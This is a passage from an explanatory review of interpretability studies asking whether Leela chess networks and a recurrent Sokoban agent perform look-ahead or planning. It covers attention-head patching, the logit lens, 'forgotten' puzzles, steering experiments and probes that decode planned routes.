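- L13H3 plays a smaller part in lines such as 11223 and 11233.
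- L11H10 and L11H13 matter when several moves land on one square, as in 111 puzzles. But zeroing the attention entries between the squares of the line shows little effect, so it isn't clear what these two heads contribute.

The descriptions don't fit every case. Cruz associates L12H17 with lines that begin with a capture on the first move's square and end on two different squares, but patching it also has a strong effect on 11222 and 12223 puzzles. L12H12 doesn't behave as expected in 12334 puzzles, and in 12344 puzzles it seems to do something else entirely.

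The AAC pattern stands out on moves 3 to 5 as it does on moves 1 to 3. There would be no reason for this if Leela had learned a separate routine for each depth, so some of the machinery seems to be reusable. But Leela doesn't seem to repeat one general step at each depth, as a tree search does. If it did, it shouldn't matter much whether the opponent's reply lands on the square of the previous move, because the rules for generating the next position are the same either way.

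The order of the layers also counts against a simple chain from late moves to early ones. Minimax passes a value up one level at a time, so the result of the 5th move would reach the 3rd and then the 1st. L12H12 can't do both steps, because all its transfers happen in the same layer and whatever it brings to the 3rd move's square can only leave in a later one. Its direct connection from the 5th move's square to the 1st's skips the 3rd's. A later head could still complete the chain, but nobody has shown one doing so.

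A result from a different chess network also fits poorly with the idea that each further move takes another round of computation. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer transformer that imitates human players and takes the player's rating as an input. He removed each attention head in turn and calculated the average layer at which the heads affect a move. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifts this average to later layers for every type of move he tested.

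Relative to the best other move in the same position, the shift is 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. If longer lines needed more rounds, one might expect it to increase with the length of the mate. The shift is 0.51 layers for knight forks of king and queen, so the type of tactic matters more than its length. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment measures how much the computation moves as the rating rises, not how many layers a long mate needs. Maia-3's training also rewards human-like moves over correct ones.

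*Chessformer* (2026), which describes the architecture behind Maia-3 and the newer Leela networks, also reports many internal features in Maia-3 that correspond to motifs such as forks and pins. These features are most active on the squares involved in the tactic. A network with such features could handle many positions by combining familiar tactical patterns. Cruz says that his experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

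### Two good lines

To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz selected puzzles where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move each had to have a probability of at least 70%. One of the two lines had to be the correct solution. The two first moves could not share a square, and neither could the player's two follow-up moves. Only about 600 of the 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles met these and a few other criteria.

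For the two lines, A and B, the patching experiments use an altered board on which both first moves are still legal but much less attractive than on the original board.

Patching the target of B's first move consistently raises the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. This is expected, because Leela computes B's score partly from that square. Patching the target of B's 3rd move often raises the odds of A's first move too, which is more interesting because that square has no such direct connection to the output. The samples are small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles in the four sets that Cruz plots, and in at least half of the puzzles the two first moves weren't really equally likely to begin with.

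It is tempting to conclude that the network evaluates both lines and switches to A when B gets worse. But the same result would appear without any internal comparison, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to one. Suppose that only the two first moves have an appreciable probability, and call their raw scores $a$ and $b$. Then

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = a - b$$

If the scores $a$ and $b$ are equal, moves A and B each have a probability of 50%. If patching lowers $b$ by 1 and leaves $a$ unchanged, A's probability rises to 73%. The experiment therefore shows that information about B's later move supports B's first move, but not that anything about B affects the network's assessment of A.

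This finding is still important because it means Leela often looks ahead on a line it may not play. Leela therefore meets one requirement of a tree search, which is to examine alternatives that it goes on to reject.

To test for an earlier comparison, one could measure the raw scores instead of the log odds. If patching B's 3rd move changed $a$, the lines would be interacting before the final step. Litman measures raw scores in Maia-3 because they don't depend on the other moves' scores, but he didn't study competing lines.

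The available evidence suggests that Leela processes the lines mostly in parallel. In the two-line puzzles, L12H12 moves information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's within each line, with no significant transfer between lines. Lin and colleagues find a similar separation in BT4. They took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves and divided the number of shared features by the total number of distinct features. The result averages 7.05%, which corresponds to about 13 shared features out of each move's 100. In positions where the network strongly favours one move, it falls to 1.63%, or about 3 shared features out of each move's 100.

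They also measured how much suppressing one feature changes features in later layers. In those clear-cut positions, the effect averages 67.1% among features for the same move, but only 1.8% between features for different moves. The substitute layers reproduce the real ones imperfectly, and features that favour a move needn't describe a whole line of play. But if Leela had an elaborate internal procedure for comparing its top two moves, one would expect more influence between their features.

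The scores do compete at the output, but whether this amounts to comparing evaluated lines depends on what the scores mean. If each first move's score reflected the value of the position at the end of its line, choosing the highest would be much like the last step of minimax. An experimenter could test this by varying the outcome of line B, for example by having it win a rook, a pawn or nothing, and checking whether B's score falls accordingly. Cruz did not vary the outcomes this way.

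Some evidence suggests that the scores are not simply such values. Sandmann and colleagues used Leela's win estimate to compare the position after the correct move with the position after the wrong move Leela chose. In 97.0% of puzzles where an intermediate layer had the solution and the final output didn't, the estimate was higher after the correct move. A search one move deep using this estimate would therefore have corrected nearly all of these errors. However, these puzzles are a selected group of failures, and Leela may come closer to comparing outcomes in other positions.

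The informal test that Jenner described to Filan avoids the competition between moves. In that test, the win estimate stayed high until his team had disrupted both of the two mating sequences. This suggests that the network takes a maximum over the two lines, but a network that added up evidence of a win could behave the same way. Suppose that each mate adds 3 to the log odds of winning, starting from zero. The chance of winning is then 99.8% with both mates, 95% with one and 50% with none. Even with this simple addition, removing both mates lowers the estimate by far more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

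Cruz also tested positions with two mates. He built them by hand because none of the Lichess puzzles had two different first moves that each led to mate in two with the 112 pattern. In these positions, unlike in the main experiment, L12H12 also connected the third move of one line to the first move of the other. This could reflect a comparison of the two lines, or the head could be matching plausible squares without distinguishing between the lines. Leela sometimes played neither mate, so these positions are a poor basis for a general claim.

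None of these experiments tests how the network handles a choice by the opponent. The filters keep only lines with one probable reply, so the network doesn't need to take the minimum over several replies, as minimax does in the Pacman example.

### An argument from composed problems

p.b.'s September 2024 post, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, objects that Leela may have learned multi-move patterns. It also describes an experiment on what chess players call calculation, which means playing out moves in one's head and judging the resulting position. The experiment is based on the idea that a network that finds a move by calculating a forced mate should also evaluate the position as winning, whereas one that merely recognises a promising pattern may pick the same move without doing so.

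p.b. tested this on composed problems, which people invent to be hard to guess and which rarely resemble positions from real games. From 193,704 problems on the website of the German association Schwalbe, p.b. kept the 1,895 that follow normal rules, have a solution confirmed by the chess engine Stockfish and contain only one winning move. Of these, 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela picks the correct first move in slightly more than half of the problems. Its estimated chance of winning averages about 40% in the mates it solves and about 30% in those it doesn't, whatever the length of the mate. The estimate also follows the balance of material. When White is far enough behind, it drops to about zero even in problems where Leela has picked the winning move, whereas a person who had seen the mate would ignore the missing pieces.

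The third finding is that Leela solves longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas a person or a search program would find the longer ones harder. This is weaker evidence than the win estimates. p.b. suggests that short problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves in which to be clever. If so, length is confounded with surprise, and even a network that does some look-ahead could show this trend.

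p.b. concedes that the results are compatible with a mixture, in which patterns do most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps, but still rules out that calculation accounts for a substantial part of Leela's strength. A member of the team behind the original study replied that the problems are probably too hard. Leela may get many first moves right because they look natural, without knowing why they work. The original study used its small-network filter to exclude such cases. p.b. had considered a similar filter, but expected critics to say that it selected problems that transformers are bad at.

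The reply seems right about what the data can show. When Jenner and colleagues disrupted future moves in their own puzzles, both the win estimate and the probability of the correct move fell. Look-ahead therefore affects the win estimate in some tactical positions from real games, but p.b.'s results suggest that it often doesn't in unfamiliar ones. This limits how general the mechanism can be, and the team member also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

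Ordinary puzzles show the opposite trend with length. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of Lichess mates in one, 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% of mates in three, 77.6% of mates in four and 70.7% of mates in five, according to Lin and colleagues. This looks like the decline p.b. expected of a calculating player, but longer puzzles also require more correct moves. If a solution counts only when every move is right, and a mate in five becomes a typical mate in four after the first move, BT4 finds the first move in about 70.7/77.6, or 91%, of mates in five. The same calculation gives 87% for mates in four and 92% for mates in three, so most of the decline from mates in three to mates in five could come from requiring every move to be right.

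Training can also make a network better at short mates but worse at long ones. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained BT4 further through self-play without search. When nothing kept the network close to its original policy, it became more likely to produce the full solution to short mates, but its typical probability of producing a full mate in five fell to 7% of the original value. The same training also concentrated the network's probability on fewer moves, and a long line becomes very unlikely if even one of its moves loses nearly all its probability. This could explain the result even if short and long mates don't rely on different knowledge.

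p.b. proposed another test, which is to retrain Leela on help mates, problems in which both sides cooperate to get one king mated. A general look-ahead procedure should transfer well to this task, while patterns learned from normal games should be of little use. The team member expected Leela to learn help mates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition than to search. The two sides therefore disagree about what a success would mean, and p.b. also expected the result to be hard to interpret.

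## When Leela computes the right move and plays another

A tree search ends by playing the move with the best result. A network that looks ahead has no such rule, and its later layers can outweigh whatever the look-ahead contributes. Jenner and colleagues could not study cases where this happens because they kept only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong and found thousands in which it ranks the correct move first partway through its computation but not at the end.

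### A move from every layer

To find out which move Leela would play if it stopped partway through its layers, Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. The lens feeds the activations from a chosen layer straight into the output stage, skipping the layers in between. In Leela, the output stage then computes a probability for every legal move from the vectors on all 64 squares, as it normally does.

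Skipping layers needs some care in this network. Each layer consists of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, which processes the vector on each square separately. After each of these two steps, Leela adds the result to the residual stream and normalises the sum, which keeps the numbers in a standard range:

$$h' = \operatorname{Norm}(\alpha h + \text{Attention}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \operatorname{Norm}(\alpha h' + \text{FeedForward}(h'))$$

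Here $h$ is the vector that enters the layer and $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. The output stage normally receives vectors that have passed through every normalisation, so Sandmann and colleagues set the attention and feed-forward terms of the later layers to zero but keep the normalisation steps. This method needs no new training. The tuned lens, an alternative, trains a decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements Sandmann and colleagues were looking for.

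Leela solves one of their examples, which closely resembles the knight puzzle from the original study. Black gives up a knight on g3 with check, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h6. Layer numbering starts at 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Layer | Knight to g3 (correct) | Queen check on g1 | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | <1% | 1% | <1% |
| 6 | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| 9 | 19% | 49% | 9% |
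| 12 | 28% | 3% | 52% |
| 13 | 49% | 2% | 10% |
| Final | 88% | <1% | <1% |

The queen check just loses the queen. Sandmann and colleagues describe the rook move, which ranks first at layer 12, as a positional idea. But it is also the mating move played one turn too early, so the output stage may be picking up information about the third move before the network has linked it to the knight sacrifice, though a single puzzle isn't enough to tell.

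To measure how good these intermediate choices are, the researchers had the readouts play each other in a tournament. They anchored the ratings to another Leela network with a known rating.

| Readout after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Final layer | 2268 |

The rating rises by 642 points up to layer 5, by only 89 over the next five layers, and by 1,186 from layer 10 to the end. Bots that played moves from the same readouts on Lichess show a similar late jump, although they could play only other bots, and the weakest repeatedly faced the same few opponents.

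Although the rating plateaus in the middle layers, patching finds information about the 3rd move there. That information can't affect the choice of first move until a later layer carries it to one of the first move's squares. L12H12, the head that often does this, is in the layer where the rating starts to rise steeply. This fits the idea that look-ahead contributes to the jump, though the late layers surely do other useful things.

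### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They searched the Lichess collection of about 900,000 puzzles, using filters like those in the original study, and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves. They also required the full network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once its position is reached, so Leela can finish these combinations even though it doesn't start them.

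In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. Leela replaces the correct move with a quiet one, neither a capture nor a check, in 68.3% of cases. The high sacrifice rate is partly due to the filters, which favour sacrifices among solved puzzles too. In a fairer comparison, using a sample of 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

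Many of the forgotten puzzles have short solutions. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of these are mates in two. In one of them, Black should take on f1 with the queen, giving check. This move has a probability of 46% after layer 0 and 88% after layer 12, but only 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the final output. Leela's first choice is to retreat the queen to c8.

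The 46% after layer 0 is a reason for caution about the definition, because a single layer can't have worked out a mate in two. Sandmann and colleagues observe that early layers tend to favour greedy captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are captures, so some of them probably rank first early on for reasons unrelated to the solution.

The changes at the end of the network are harder to attribute to this. The correct move ranks first after layer 13 in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, and after the last layer's attention step in 63.4%. Only the last feed-forward network follows that step, so it must displace the correct move in those 63.4%. It processes each square separately and can't bring in information from other squares.

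### What the win estimate adds

The 97.0% of puzzles mentioned earlier, in which Leela's win estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move it chooses, are forgotten puzzles. Leela makes each estimate in a separate run on the position after that move. Its estimated chance of winning averages 21.6% on the puzzle position and 75.6% after the correct move. In the puzzle with the queen capture on f1, the estimate is 1.4% before the capture and 99.8% after it.

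Sandmann and colleagues explain the low figure by comparing the estimate with an average over Leela's own moves:

$$V(s) \approx \sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s \to m)$$

$V(s)$ is the player's estimated chance of winning in position $s$, $\pi(m)$ is the probability that Leela gives to move $m$, and $V(s \to m)$ is the same player's estimated chance after that move. In forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side averages 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that Leela gives directly. The correct move has an average probability of 16.9% and contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points, more than half.

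Minimax would take the maximum over the moves instead of this average, so even a one-move search would have put the chance of winning at 75.6% or more on average. Leela's estimate behaves more like a forecast of how the game would go if Leela chose its moves without search. The formula describes only estimates averaged over many puzzles, so the network could still be comparing moves internally. The formula offers another explanation for Jenner's informal test with two mates. When his team disrupted only one of them, an average over Leela's moves would also have stayed high if the network shifted its probability to the other.

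### Look-ahead in the puzzles Leela gets wrong

Leela might fail at these puzzles because its look-ahead breaks down. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original study's three main experiments: patching squares, cutting one attention entry and training probes.

They mostly used the original network and gave it the history of the game each puzzle came from, whereas Jenner et al. and Cruz had studied a fine-tuned version. The patching results follow the same pattern in both versions, so it is less likely that fine-tuning created the mechanism.

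Patching the target square of the 3rd move again has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and the effect fades after layer 11. In 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for this test, the effect exceeds the 95th percentile of the effects of patching a random square. The effects are somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the correct move's low starting probability, which leaves less room for it to fall. But log odds have no lower limit, so weaker look-ahead could also contribute.

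Removing the attention entry in L12H12 that connects the target square of the 3rd move to that of the 1st lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, as it did in the solved ones. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, removing this entry lowers the log odds more than removing the head's other 4,095 entries together. In the puzzle with the queen capture, it reduces the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

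The probes identify the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in the solved ones. Probes on a network with random weights also do worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap is probably because those positions are harder to decode.

These tests show that Leela represents the winning continuation and that this representation still supports the correct move. To test whether it also causes that move to rank first to begin with, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. They then cut attention entries and checked whether the move stayed first.

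| Entries cut | Correct move loses first place after layer 13 |
|---|---|
| The 3rd-to-1st entry in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The 3rd-to-1st entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |

In 44.4% of these puzzles, the correct move leads only because of information about the 3rd move. In the remaining 55.6%, it keeps its lead without either entry. The information may reach it by another route, as the researchers point out, or simpler heuristics may favour the move. Their conclusion that Leela computes the correct solution and then doesn't use it is well supported for some forgotten puzzles, but it hasn't been shown for all 8,648.

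### A preference for safe moves

The moves Leela drops are mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, and it mostly plays quiet moves instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine from 2016. Each term scores one aspect of a position, such as king safety or the threats against a player's pieces.

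For a term $c$ and a layer $\ell$, they compute

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ in the readout after layer $\ell$, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ the position after the move. Suppose that a layer gives 70% to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that worsens it by 30. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. If a later layer gives the first move 90%, the preference rises to 15.

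On average across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers lean towards moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers shift towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This shift coincides with the loss of correct moves but doesn't show that it causes the loss. Sandmann and colleagues therefore pushed the network in the opposite direction. For each term, they calculated which change to the activations would most increase the network's preference for it, and averaged the result over positions and squares to get a single direction $v$ of length 1. They then added this direction to the vector on every square:

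$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\overline{\lVert h\rVert}\,v$$

Here, $\overline{\lVert h\rVert}$ is the average length of the activation vectors in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. This $\alpha$ is not the constant from the normalisation formula. A negative $\alpha$ reduces the term's influence on the network.

The best setting reduces the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with $\alpha = -0.5$. This is a large change, half as long as a typical activation vector. On the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, Leela then solves 519 that it had failed and fails 129 that it had solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The researchers chose the setting on these puzzles and then applied it to the forgotten set, after removing puzzles that appear in both. The setting recovered 71.7% of the remaining 8,595.

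Random directions help much less, so the effect doesn't come only from disturbing the network. The threat term might also simply mark captures and checks, so Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 terms separates such moves from others. Terms that separate them better also tend to steer better. Three of the four safety-related terms still recover more than this relationship predicts, while the fourth, the player's own king safety, recovers only slightly more.

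The 71.7% is good evidence that a preference for safety helps keep these moves from being played, but weaker evidence that the network had fully worked out each solution. Aggressive moves often solve puzzles, so a push towards aggression should help even when the network has not found the answer. The same setting does solve 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles in which the correct move never ranked first in any layer. It recovers more of the forgotten puzzles in that sample (62.4%), but many of those need only a small push because the correct move already has a fair amount of probability.

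When Sandmann and colleagues increased the weight on the vulnerability of the opponent's king at layer 2, the network recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, the correct move's probability stays close to its usual values through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appears only in the final layer. The early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening what the last layer does, rather than by helping the network find a better solution along the way.

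Nobody yet knows how the last layer implements the preference. The Stockfish terms are stand-ins written by people and applied only to the position one move ahead, and Leela may use quite different features that correlate with them. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but they patched and steered only one network.

### What the training asked for

Leela learned to match the results of a tree search, so if that search also preferred the safe move, Leela would be playing as it was trained to. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data.

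On average, the search spends 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and it visits this move most often in 99.4% of the puzzles. Had these positions come up in training, the network would have received a strong push towards the solution. The training loss for one position is

$$L = -\sum_m t(m)\ln \pi(m)$$

where $t(m)$ is the share of the search's visits that go to move $m$. A lower value means a better match. In forgotten puzzles, the loss averages 1.72 for the readout after layer 13 and 2.22 for the final output, so the last layer makes the match worse. In solved puzzles, it improves the match, from 1.03 to 0.52.

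Selection accounts for part of this contrast, since puzzles are classed as forgotten or solved by the final output. The search results aren't affected by this selection, and they rule out the explanation that Leela learned to avoid these particular sacrifices because its training target avoided them.

A more plausible explanation is that caution usually helps, because most tempting sacrifices in ordinary games are bad. A network that must use the same weights for every position can lower its average loss by discounting them. The last layer adds about 600 rating points in the tournament, so it clearly improves play overall. Lichess puzzles, by contrast, are selected for positions in which one surprising move wins. Even there, reducing the network's caution through steering lost 129 puzzles, and an improvement on puzzles is no evidence that the steered network would play better games.

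### What the engine's search repairs

The tree search that Leela's engine runs around the network starts with the network's move probabilities. In each position, it follows the move $m$ with the highest value of

$$q_m + c\,\pi(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{n_{\text{all}}}}{n_m + 1}$$

Here $q_m$ is the average result the search has found so far after the move, $\pi(m)$ is again the probability that the network gives the move, $n_m$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $n_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The second term, weighted by $c$, makes the search try promising moves that it has rarely visited. When the search reaches a new position, the engine runs the network on it and converts the estimate into the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. It then works back through the moves that led there, adding this number to each move's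 average and reversing the sign at each turn. The engine scores checkmates exactly, without running the network.

In tree search, the engine sets up the board after the sacrifice as a separate position and runs all 15 layers on it, which a single pass does not do. In the puzzle with the queen capture, one visit to the correct move returns a value of almost +1, while every other move leads to a position that the network evaluates as almost certainly lost. The correct move's low initial probability delays its first visit but has little effect afterwards.

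Sandmann and colleagues measured how many forgotten puzzles the engine solves with different search budgets, counted in nodes (positions in the search tree). With one node, the engine plays the network's first choice. They also replaced the final move probabilities with the readout after layer 13, leaving the win estimates unchanged.

| Nodes | Final layer's probabilities | Layer 13's probabilities |
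|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With eight nodes of search, the engine solves more than half of the puzzles that the network fails without search. The last layer increases the number of nodes the search needs in these puzzles, but it helps small searches in puzzles that the network solves on its own. In those, the engine always finds the correct move with a single node, compared with 76.7% of the time when it uses the probabilities after layer 13.

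The search that generates training targets still missed the solution in 49 forgotten puzzles, although Stockfish confirms that the solution wins in all of them. In most of these, Leela wrongly rates the position after the correct move as losing, so the search soon stops visiting it.

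## How a Sokoban agent stores a plan as directions on squares

Leela has to finish its look-ahead in a single pass through its layers, but the Sokoban agents keep a memory between actions. This lets them start a plan on the first step and keep improving it while they play. Researchers have read a kind of map out of that memory, with an arrow on each square where the agent is going to walk or push a box.

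### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

In the version of Sokoban that researchers use for these agents, the playable area is 8 × 8 squares, and the player must push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player can't pull boxes.

A box in a corner stays there for the rest of the level, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a wall can slide along it but can't leave it. Even a correct push can lose the level if it comes too early, since a box on its target may block the only way to another box. Sokoban has no opponent, so it has no equivalent of the minimum step in minimax. It is difficult because the agent can make a level unsolvable long before anything visibly goes wrong.

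### A network with no model of the game

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the DRC agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* to test whether a network with no special planning machinery could learn to plan. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and a penalty of 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The agent has no simulator for trying out moves and no search procedure. At each step it receives the current board and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of its future reward.

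The standard version has three layers and runs all of them three times before each action:

$$s_n = f(s_{n-1}, i), \qquad n = 1, 2, 3$$

Here $i$ is the encoded board, $s_n$ is the memory after tick $n$, and $f$ is a three-layer update that is the same at every tick. The memory carries over to the next action. Each layer's memory includes a "cell state" of 32 numbers for every square of the board. In the agent Bush and colleagues studied, each convolution combines a square with its eight neighbours, so detailed information mostly travels a short distance at a time. A separate connection gives every square a summary of the whole board.

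After a billion training steps, the DRC agent solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. Guez and colleagues also trained networks structured to imitate planning methods. One that rolls out imagined futures solved 84%, and one built like a search tree solved 57%. On the hardest levels, a DRC agent with nine layers and one tick solved 80% in under 48 minutes of computing. A handwritten tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% but took 10 hours.

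### Extra time before the first move

Researchers give the agent more computation by overriding its first few actions, so that the network keeps running while the board stays the same. Guez and colleagues found that up to ten of these "thinking steps" improved results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory isn't laid out as a grid, didn't improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and found that six thinking steps raised its solve rate by 4.7%, though the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. In levels the agent solved only with the extra time, its usual mistake without it was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Levels that need more thinking steps also tend to have longer solutions.

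However, the thinking time the agent needs for a level does not correlate with the number of states that A\*, a standard search algorithm, expands to solve it. The agent's thinking time therefore depends on something other than how much search through board positions the level requires.

The agent also spends extra time without any prompting. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box and returns to where it was, although every step costs reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They argue that training encourages the habit because it gives the network more ticks before an irreversible push, and they tested this in three ways:

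- Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- They trained new agents with a "do nothing" action that cost less than a move. The cheaper this action was, the more the agents used it, while the total time spent in cycles, including idle steps, stayed roughly constant.

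The third test is the most informative about training, because an agent that was just wandering would have no particular reason to stand still instead of moving in cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a small fraction of the cycles may be accidental.

To find out what improves during the extra time, one has to look at the memory.

### Two labels for each square

Bush and colleagues trained a standard DRC agent for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels of the kind it had trained on. A push in Sokoban directly affects only neighbouring squares, and the network has separate memory for each square, so they guessed that it might also store its plan square by square. They defined two concepts:

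- *Agent approach direction*: whether the agent will step onto this square again before the level ends and, if so, the direction from which it will next enter.
- *Box push direction*: whether the agent will push a box off this square again and, if so, which way it will push the next one.

Each concept has five possible labels, the four directions and "never". Suppose that five squares lie in a row, with the agent on the first, a box on the second and a target on the fifth, and that the agent pushes the box straight to the target. The labels at the start, written as directions of movement, are:

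| Square | 1 (agent) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach | never | right | right | right | never |
| Box push | never | right | right | right | never |

After the first push, the agent is on square 2 and the box on square 3, and both labels on square 2 change to "never". If the agent had started on the far side of the target, the approach labels would also trace its walk around the box, while the push labels would be the same.

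### Reading the labels from the memory

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes (about 107,000 board positions) and tested them on another 1,000 episodes. A 1×1 probe has 160 coefficients and takes as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square. A 3×3 probe has 1,440 coefficients and also uses the numbers for the eight surrounding squares. The baseline probes use the same patch of the raw board instead.

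Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore use the macro F1 score. For each label, they compute

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the probe's uses of that label that are correct, and $R$ is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. The macro score is the plain average over the five labels, so "never" counts no more than "left". Averaging the scores that they list for the individual labels gives:

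| Concept | Patch | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach | 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach | 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push | 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push | 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The agent's memory of a single square predicts the direction for that square nearly as well as its memory of nine squares does, so the direction is mostly stored at the square itself. All three layers hold a version of the plan.

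The baseline is weak, though, because a 1×1 probe receives only the contents of its own square, such as a wall or a box, which isn't enough to predict a route. A copy of the agent with random weights would be a stronger baseline, because it also mixes information from across the board. The table shows that the trained network gathers distant information into each square in a form that a probe can easily read, but not that the network uses it.

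Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". They trained linear probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the agent's action between one and ten steps ahead. These probes have 10,240 coefficients, yet they did only somewhat better than the baseline. The agent doesn't seem to store its plan as a list of actions, at least not one that a linear probe can read.

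### How the arrows spread

The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The plans for the boxes contained fewer mistakes than the plans for the agent's movements. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network mainly works out where the boxes should go and adds the agent's movements where needed.

Bush and colleagues then followed the arrows from tick to tick in levels designed to make the process easy to see. Some routes grow from a box towards a target, and others grow backwards from a target until they reach a box or join a route coming the other way. Several routes can grow during the same tick, since a convolution applies the same update everywhere at once. They call this "parallelized bidirectional search".

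Routes also change when they don't work. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a corridor to the nearest target. But the box would block the corridor, and the agent could never reach the side it needs to push from next. Within a few ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In other levels, two routes end at the same target, and one later switches to a free target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, a new route formed around it.

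When the researchers made the opposite change, removing a wall to open a shorter route, the plan switched to that route in only three of five example levels. A program that kept comparing the lengths of all available routes would have switched in all five. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent represents some routes as complete and needing no further work.

These descriptions are all qualitative. Bush and colleagues usually give five examples of each pattern and don't count how often it occurs in ordinary levels. Some of the apparent growth could also come from the probe. The direction of the next push may be easier to predict near a box or a target, so the probe might decode arrows there first even if the network didn't build the route outwards from its ends. Later work tests this more directly by studying the weights that extend the paths.

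The improvement over time, by contrast, has been measured. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps in 1,000 episodes and found that the macro F1 scores for both concepts rose over the 15 ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same trend for box directions in their agent, and the routes it represented also became longer. While the agent walked in circles, the accuracy score for its plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at matching times when it wasn't circling. But the plans were also worse when a circle began, with a score of 51% against 68%, so they had more room to improve.

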